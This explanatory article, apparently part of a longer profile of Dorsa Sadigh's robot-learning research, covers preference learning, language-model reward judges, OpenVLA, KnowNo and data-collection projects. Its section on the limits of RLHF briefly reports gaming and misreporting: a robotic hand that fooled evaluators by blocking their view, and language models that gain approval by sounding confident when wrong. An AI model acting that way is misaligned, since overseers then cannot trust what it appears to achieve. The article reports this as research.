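where a_predicted is the action the robot would have taken, a_shown is the teacher's action and λ sets how large a difference is acceptable. Discarding incompatible steps after the fact brought the worst operator's result on the nut task back to 13.3%. It didn't always work. In a task where the robot put a hammer in a drawer, success with one operator's data stayed at 4% after filtering, against 24.7% with the original demonstrations alone.

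Gandhi and colleagues then used the score to coach people while they were teaching. A teacher first watched five examples in the original style. During her demonstration, a light was green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of her actions were completely incompatible, the system rejected the demonstration and showed her the three worst moments next to a similar original demonstration.

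| Task | People | Original data only | With unguided teachers | With guided teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Egg from pan to plate (real robot) | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The striking egg result comes from four people who all taught without guidance first and with guidance second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The hammer task used the same order. Only the nut task assigned people to the two conditions at random, and the difference there was about six percentage points, with wide variation between teachers.

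The coaching also lets the robot's existing behavior shape what the person teaches, reversing the usual direction of influence. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats the first operator's way as correct. If that operator pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer every later teacher to do the same, whatever they prefer. This does little harm when the choice is arbitrary, as with the nut, but when people care about the difference, the robot learns what its first teacher wanted.

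### A language model in place of the human judge

Some goals are hard to express as features. A person may want software to negotiate for her in a "versatile" way but be unable to write a formula for versatility. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to judge the behaviour instead. The user gives a few examples of what she wants and briefly explains each. An agent then learns to negotiate by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by reward. After each attempt, GPT-3 receives a description of the task, the user's examples, a transcript of the attempt and a question asking whether the attempt meets her goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no".

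In the main test, the agent bargained with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. When GPT-3 supplied the reward, using three examples per style, the trained agents matched the intended style 80% of the time on average. They matched it 33% of the time when a conventional model trained on the same examples supplied the reward, and 84% when the researchers used the true reward. The conventional model needed hundreds more examples to label negotiations as accurately as GPT-3. In a simpler game about dividing money, removing the explanation from a single example reduced GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

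The "true" rewards were simple rules that the researchers had written, such as never making the same proposal twice for "versatile". To test real preferences, they asked ten people to each choose a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and label three negotiations. Participants rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on reversed labels. This shows that GPT-3 could distinguish a style from its opposite, which is easier than meeting a person's wishes in detail. The person also only writes the prompt, and GPT-3 makes all the judgements during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes later work in which AI models learn or write reward functions for control tasks with no human involvement.

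### The limits of feedback

Chatbot developers also use comparisons in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the chatbot's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and further training adjusts the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Sadigh co-authored *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which reviews what can go wrong and separates problems that better practice could solve from those that would require a different method.

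One of the solvable problems arose when researchers used feedback from people who saw only flat images of a scene to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. Showing people more of the scene should help.

Better images don't help when the task is too hard to judge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. Training also rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so a model can gain by misleading them, for example by sounding confident when it is wrong. Careful feedback is expensive, so any fixed budget forces a choice between quality and quantity.

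Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about language models, but the first two problems apply to cars as well. A person who watches two short clips of a merge can say which looks better, but she can't see that one of them would end in a crash once in ten thousand attempts. If she likes assertive driving, her answers may also lower the weight on distance from other cars, and the 2017 method sets no minimum for it. For both reasons, a car that learns from preferences still needs a separate safety specification.

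In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov, Sadigh and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the assumption that people compare trajectories by their total reward. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two clips in which it doesn't get there both have a total reward of zero, even if it moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. The standard model therefore predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, but most people would choose the clip in which it moves towards the goal. Hejna and colleagues instead assumed that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one available.

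This change also makes the reward function unnecessary. In a standard framework that favours policies with some randomness, the negative of an action's regret equals α log π*(a | s), where π* is the best policy, π*(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and α is a constant. The probability that a person prefers clip A then becomes

exp(S_A) / [exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)], with S = α Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)

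where γ, the discount factor, gives later steps less weight. Training adjusts the policy π directly until it predicts the recorded preferences. With α and γ set to 1, suppose a policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.2 and 0.25. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the policy predicts that people choose A 80% of the time. If they choose it more often than that, training makes A's actions more likely.

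On simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, the method matched earlier ones that used reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks. Hejna and colleagues proved that it finds the best policy given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has demonstrated, so the method needs an extra penalty to keep the robot close to its data. It also doesn't produce a reward function that engineers could inspect or give to another planner. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method and repeats the original paper's two criticisms of the older approach, that its model of preferences is doubtful and that the reinforcement learning that follows is difficult.

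The number of questions a person must answer remains a practical limit, and language can reduce it. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) uses a language model to turn a description such as "happy" into several candidate reward functions for a four-legged robot, which a person's comparisons then refine. The method produced the desired behaviour with as few as four queries, and was more accurate than either comparisons or language alone. Four two-way comparisons can distinguish at most sixteen possibilities, so most of the information must come from the language model's first proposals. People judged that the robots' movements closely matched happiness, sadness, fear and anger. Human feedback is unusually reliable for this task because the goal is a walk that looks happy to people.

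## Foundation models for robots and the people who teach them, 2022–2026

Comparisons and demonstrations take time to provide, and a robot that has learned from a few dozen of them often fails when the objects or the instructions change. In a 2023 lecture, *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, Sadigh called it "impractical" to rely on limited expert demonstrations or reward signals, since demonstrations are hard to collect and often flawed.

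Sadigh saw two possible solutions. Researchers could pool large existing datasets and train a foundation model for robots, a large model that learns from broad data and that engineers then adapt to many tasks. Or they could draw on the knowledge already in language models, as her group had done when it used GPT-3 to judge negotiations. For example, a robot tidying a room should put away a toddler's big bricks but leave an intricate Lego model alone, and it may be able to get that distinction from a language model without a demonstration. Sadigh also presented work by Suvir Mirchandani in which researchers gave a language model lists of numbers recording earlier attempts to balance a pole, each labelled with its reward, and prompted it to continue with an attempt that had a higher reward. The lists contained no words, so the model was useful only for its ability to extend patterns.

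In *Foundation Models for Robotics*, her slides for a control conference that year, Sadigh set out control engineers' reasons to doubt this approach and called their case "maybe a compelling one". The case was that controlling a robot is much harder than predicting the next word, and that the approach might need infinite data because the world is continuous. Earlier work on learned representations had reached only 40–50% success on simple control tasks, with no real sign that robots could handle new combinations of familiar things. Language models could plan tasks, but roboticists already knew how to do that, and planning may not have been the bottleneck.

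In reply, she suggested giving the models a chance and listed open questions. She didn't refute the objection about data, and many of her questions were about data too. She asked whether researchers could use simulation or videos of people, whether robots should collect their own data, and whether anyone should curate it. On curation, she wrote, "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees." She also asked what the equivalent of GPT-3's bias would be in a foundation model for robots.

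### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Sadigh was one of the eighteen researchers who released an early open model of this kind in *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024).

OpenVLA works from one camera image at a time. Two pretrained vision networks turn the image into lists of numbers, one better at capturing what things are and the other where they are. A small network converts these lists into the format that Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, uses for words. Llama 2 processes them together with an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot" and outputs seven tokens, the units in which language models normally produce text. Three tokens give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its angle, and one gives whether it opens or closes.

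To turn movements into tokens, the researchers took the range of each kind of movement in the training data, left out the most extreme 1% at either end and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. They reassigned the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least, one to each bin. If sideways movements ran from −5 to +5 cm, each bin would be about 0.4 mm wide, and a movement of +1.2 cm would fall in the 159th. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

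Kim and colleagues used imitation learning, training the model to predict the action tokens in 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. Training took two weeks on 64 processors. It has no explicit reward function or model of human behavior, so it does not separately predict what a nearby person will do. People influence its actions through the demonstrations it learns from and the instructions they give it.

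The main comparison was with RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. Over 29 tasks on two robots, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher. The advantage came from one robot, and on the other the two models did about equally well. RT-2-X was better at tasks that depended on concepts from the internet. OpenVLA had learned from nearly three times as many trajectories, so the result doesn't show that its design was better. OpenVLA typically succeeded less than 90% of the time.

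OpenVLA was also slow, producing about six actions per second on a powerful consumer graphics card, while some two-armed robots need fifty. The researchers tried storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. An 8-bit version ran at 1.2 actions per second on their test hardware, and success fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. A 4-bit version ran at 3 actions per second and succeeded 71.9% of the time. The two versions were about equally accurate on recorded data, so the researchers attributed the 8-bit version's lower success rate to its slower speed.

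Newer models have overtaken OpenVLA, though many build on it. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as the backbone for many later systems, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) credits it with making such research reproducible. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that one successor, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the bins with continuous numbers and predicts several steps at once. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most recent models use a smaller vision-language model, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Many add a separate network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. By late 2025, Sadigh's group was using one of the newer models, π0.5.

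Sadigh has also worked with Google DeepMind, listed as her affiliation on a 2023 paper about robots that ask for help. LLMpeople, a third-party directory of AI researchers, links her to the company's *Gemini Robotics* report but does not describe her role in it.

### When a robot should ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model may confidently choose the metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which lists Sadigh with a DeepMind affiliation, presents KnowNo, a system that decides when the robot should ask instead.

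The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, assigning a probability to each letter. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

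Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect N example scenarios and mark the correct option in each. They compute κ = 1 − f for that option, so κ is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. They then sort the values of κ from lowest to highest. If ε is the tolerated failure rate, the threshold q̂ is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option y for which

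f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are nine examples, ε is 0.2, and the model gives the correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The eighth-lowest κ is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If they get 0.8 and 0.15, it uses the plastic bowl. The guarantee holds because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking, so its κ is among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter version of the rule, which let them reuse the same examples for every new test. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the step in each sequence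 where the model was least confident.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person, and the language model knew only some of that person's preferences. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded 74% of the time and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, succeeded 72% of the time and asked at 72% of steps. Without any help, the robot succeeded 38% of the time. KnowNo still needed a good deal of help, asking at least once in 92% of trials. In a set of kitchen tasks, it kept to its planning target with a weaker language model by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

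In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85%, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. The 2014 handover controller needed no such assumption about the driver, because its proof covered only the time before the driver took over. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a dish. A designer worried about fires would need a stricter limit for dangerous actions.

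### Teaching by talking

With KnowNo, the robot decides when to involve the person. Sadigh's group has also worked on letting the person interrupt, and Stanford ILIAD lists a 2023 method, led by Yuchen Cui and Siddharth Karamcheti, for correcting a robot arm with phrases such as "no, to the right" while it works.

A correction like that fixes one movement, but Vocal Sandbox, a 2024 system led by Jennifer Grannen and Karamcheti, lets a user teach the robot something it will reuse. A language model translates what the user says into a short program of functions such as "go to" and "pick up". If the user asks the robot to pack a cereal bar in a lunchbox and it has no function for packing, the user breaks the request into steps: pick up the bar, go to the lunchbox, let go. The system then writes a general function for packing any object, which the user can use for the rest of the session.

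Teaching a robot takes a person's attention away from her own work. In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) moved much of this teaching to before the task. The person describes her goal, tries out commands on screen and adds functions in her own words. One user in their examples trusts the robot to pack things by itself. Another splits the action in two so that he can check how the robot will grasp an object before the robot moves it. During the task, the robot suggests the next step, for instance by asking whether to pack the hand sanitizer.

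In a study where the robot helped people pack lunch bags, the work went 38.7% faster with ProVox than with Vocal Sandbox, though some of the time saved may reflect teaching that now happens before the task. Participants also rated ProVox 27.3% easier to use and 18.4% more helpful. ProVox uses a language model to guess what the person wants from their stated goal and from what the person and robot have done so far, whereas the group's earlier systems learned an explicit reward function or human model. The robot presents its guess as a question, so the person can reject a wrong one before the robot acts.

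### Where the data comes from

Robot data is scarce. When Kim and colleagues built OpenVLA, the largest datasets of robots handling objects had at most about a million examples, and much of that material was unsuitable. They removed individual steps from the Bridge dataset in which the robot did nothing. They weighted the datasets mostly by rules of thumb from an earlier model, and dropped one varied dataset for the last third of training because the model kept predicting the actions in it poorly.

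*Re-Mix* (2024), by Joey Hejna, Sadigh and others, replaces those rules of thumb with an automatic method that chooses the weights to improve performance on whichever part of the data the robot would handle worst. According to Stanford, these weights outperformed equal ones by over 40% on average and human-chosen ones by over 20%. This result supports Sadigh's 2023 view that curation matters, but suggests that people aren't especially good at it.

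Training robots still requires more data, and operators find recording it tedious. *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turns the job into an online game. A player at home moves a small, cheap replica of a robot arm, and a real arm elsewhere copies the movements. The game has points, badges, sound effects and a leaderboard. Its tasks are playful versions of useful ones. For example, players return toy animals to their homes, which takes some of the same skills as packing a box.

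The researchers trained robots on ordinary demonstrations of three useful tasks, with and without 200 extra demonstrations from the matching game. The game data raised success by 56 percentage points on scanning a bottle and by 16 on each of the other two tasks. The 16-point gain on desk tidying was a rise from three successes to seven in 25 trials, which is weak evidence by itself. Game data also raised π0.5's success when objects started in unfamiliar positions, by 48 points for the bottle and 36 for the box. These results show that the game data is useful, but not how much worse it is than ordinary data, because none of the tests compared it with the same amount of extra ordinary data.

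Eighteen novices rated the game 24% more enjoyable than a plain interface and completed 77.1% of tasks with it, compared with 69.7% without it. The difference in ratings was statistically significant for two of the three games. Mirchandani and colleagues hope that enjoyment can replace direct payment. If it does, players should know what their play is for, and the researchers say that future versions must keep users informed about how their data is used.

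A robot can also collect training data while doing a job. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues sent a robot arm on a wheeled base into Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks to photograph the shelves. A full inventory there takes five librarians about nine months, so it happens only once every 10 to 15 years. A vision-language model identified the books in each photograph using the library's catalogue. The system kept the answers that matched the catalogue's titles and order, and the researchers retrained the model on them.

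After 2,103 shelves, the model's accuracy at identifying books had risen from 32.0% to 71.8%. Its accuracy at reading difficult text in general also rose, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. Librarians estimated that the robot had saved 18.7 hours of work. Nobody had to label the photographs, but only because librarians had already catalogued the books. Few workplaces have such a complete record of the right answers. People also had to help the robot, including 12 times on one day when it encountered unusually low shelves.

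### A change of mission

Stanford ILIAD says on its homepage that it "develops algorithms for AI agents that safely and reliably interact with people". On its 2026 research page, the group describes its mission without the word "safely", as building robots and AI agents that "learn efficiently, generalize broadly, and work alongside people". The page lists interaction with humans and other agents last of five research directions, after foundation models, data, reinforcement learning and manipulation. Sadigh's biography has changed in a similar way. For a 2023 talk, *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*, it described her interest as "safe and adaptive" interaction, while her current Stanford biography mentions agents that learn from and interact with humans. A missing adjective in a biography proves little, but the order of the research page fits what the group publishes.

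In July 2026 the group's publication list had eleven papers dated 2026. Judging by their titles and methods, two study people directly. *RoboCade* examines whether people would enjoy supplying data. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?*, Du, Grannen and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that sets the pace for runners. Most of the other nine concern reinforcement learning, manipulation or ways to generate and transfer robot skills.

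The running robot first follows the person's lead, speeding up when she closes the gap and slowing down when she falls behind, until it has found her comfortable speed. Then it sets the pace, alternating between 0.5 m/s above that speed and 0.5 m/s below it. Ten people, most of them not regular runners, ran with the robot, with an Apple Watch showing their speed, and with neither. They kept to the target pace 60.6% more accurately with the robot than with the watch, and the differences among the three conditions were statistically significant (p = 0.0127). Their speed was also 45.9% steadier, but that result was not significant. They found the robot easier and more fun. But each run lasted only two minutes, and only one other person tried the robot over several sessions, with his rating for fun dipping slightly after the first.

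Sadigh's driving work did not involve this kind of influence. The runner has agreed to be influenced, the robot displays its path and speed on a screen, and she can stop following it whenever she likes.

These changes can be read as giving people a less central role. In 2016, the car's planning centred on the driver's reward function. In the newer work, a person more often writes the instruction, answers a question, supplies demonstrations or rescues a stuck robot. OpenVLA's tests measured whether the robot completed its task, not how it would behave around people.

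The other reading is that interaction depended on having capable robots first. A robot that drops the food can't learn much about how someone likes to eat, and ProVox would be pointless if the arm couldn't pack a bag. In April 2025 Sadigh organised a Stanford conference, *Robotics in a Human-Centered World*, with Karen Liu and Allison Okamura. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported her saying that researchers were "finally at a stage" where they could think about how advances in AI might influence physical robots, and crediting better hardware. Other speakers were more cautious, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned that reliable, affordable robots would take at least a decade of steady improvement beyond laboratory demonstrations, and that people would reject robots that undermine their agency.

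The second reading explains the order of the work well. The running robot, for instance, depended on a commercial machine that could hold 2.6 m/s for an hour. The reading doesn't explain as well why safety is no longer part of the stated mission, since a more capable robot can also do more damage. In the recent experiments, safety came mostly from the set-up. A supervisor with a remote control watched the runners, and software limits kept RoboCade's arm away from the table and cameras. Such precautions are harder to use with a robot in someone's home than in a study.
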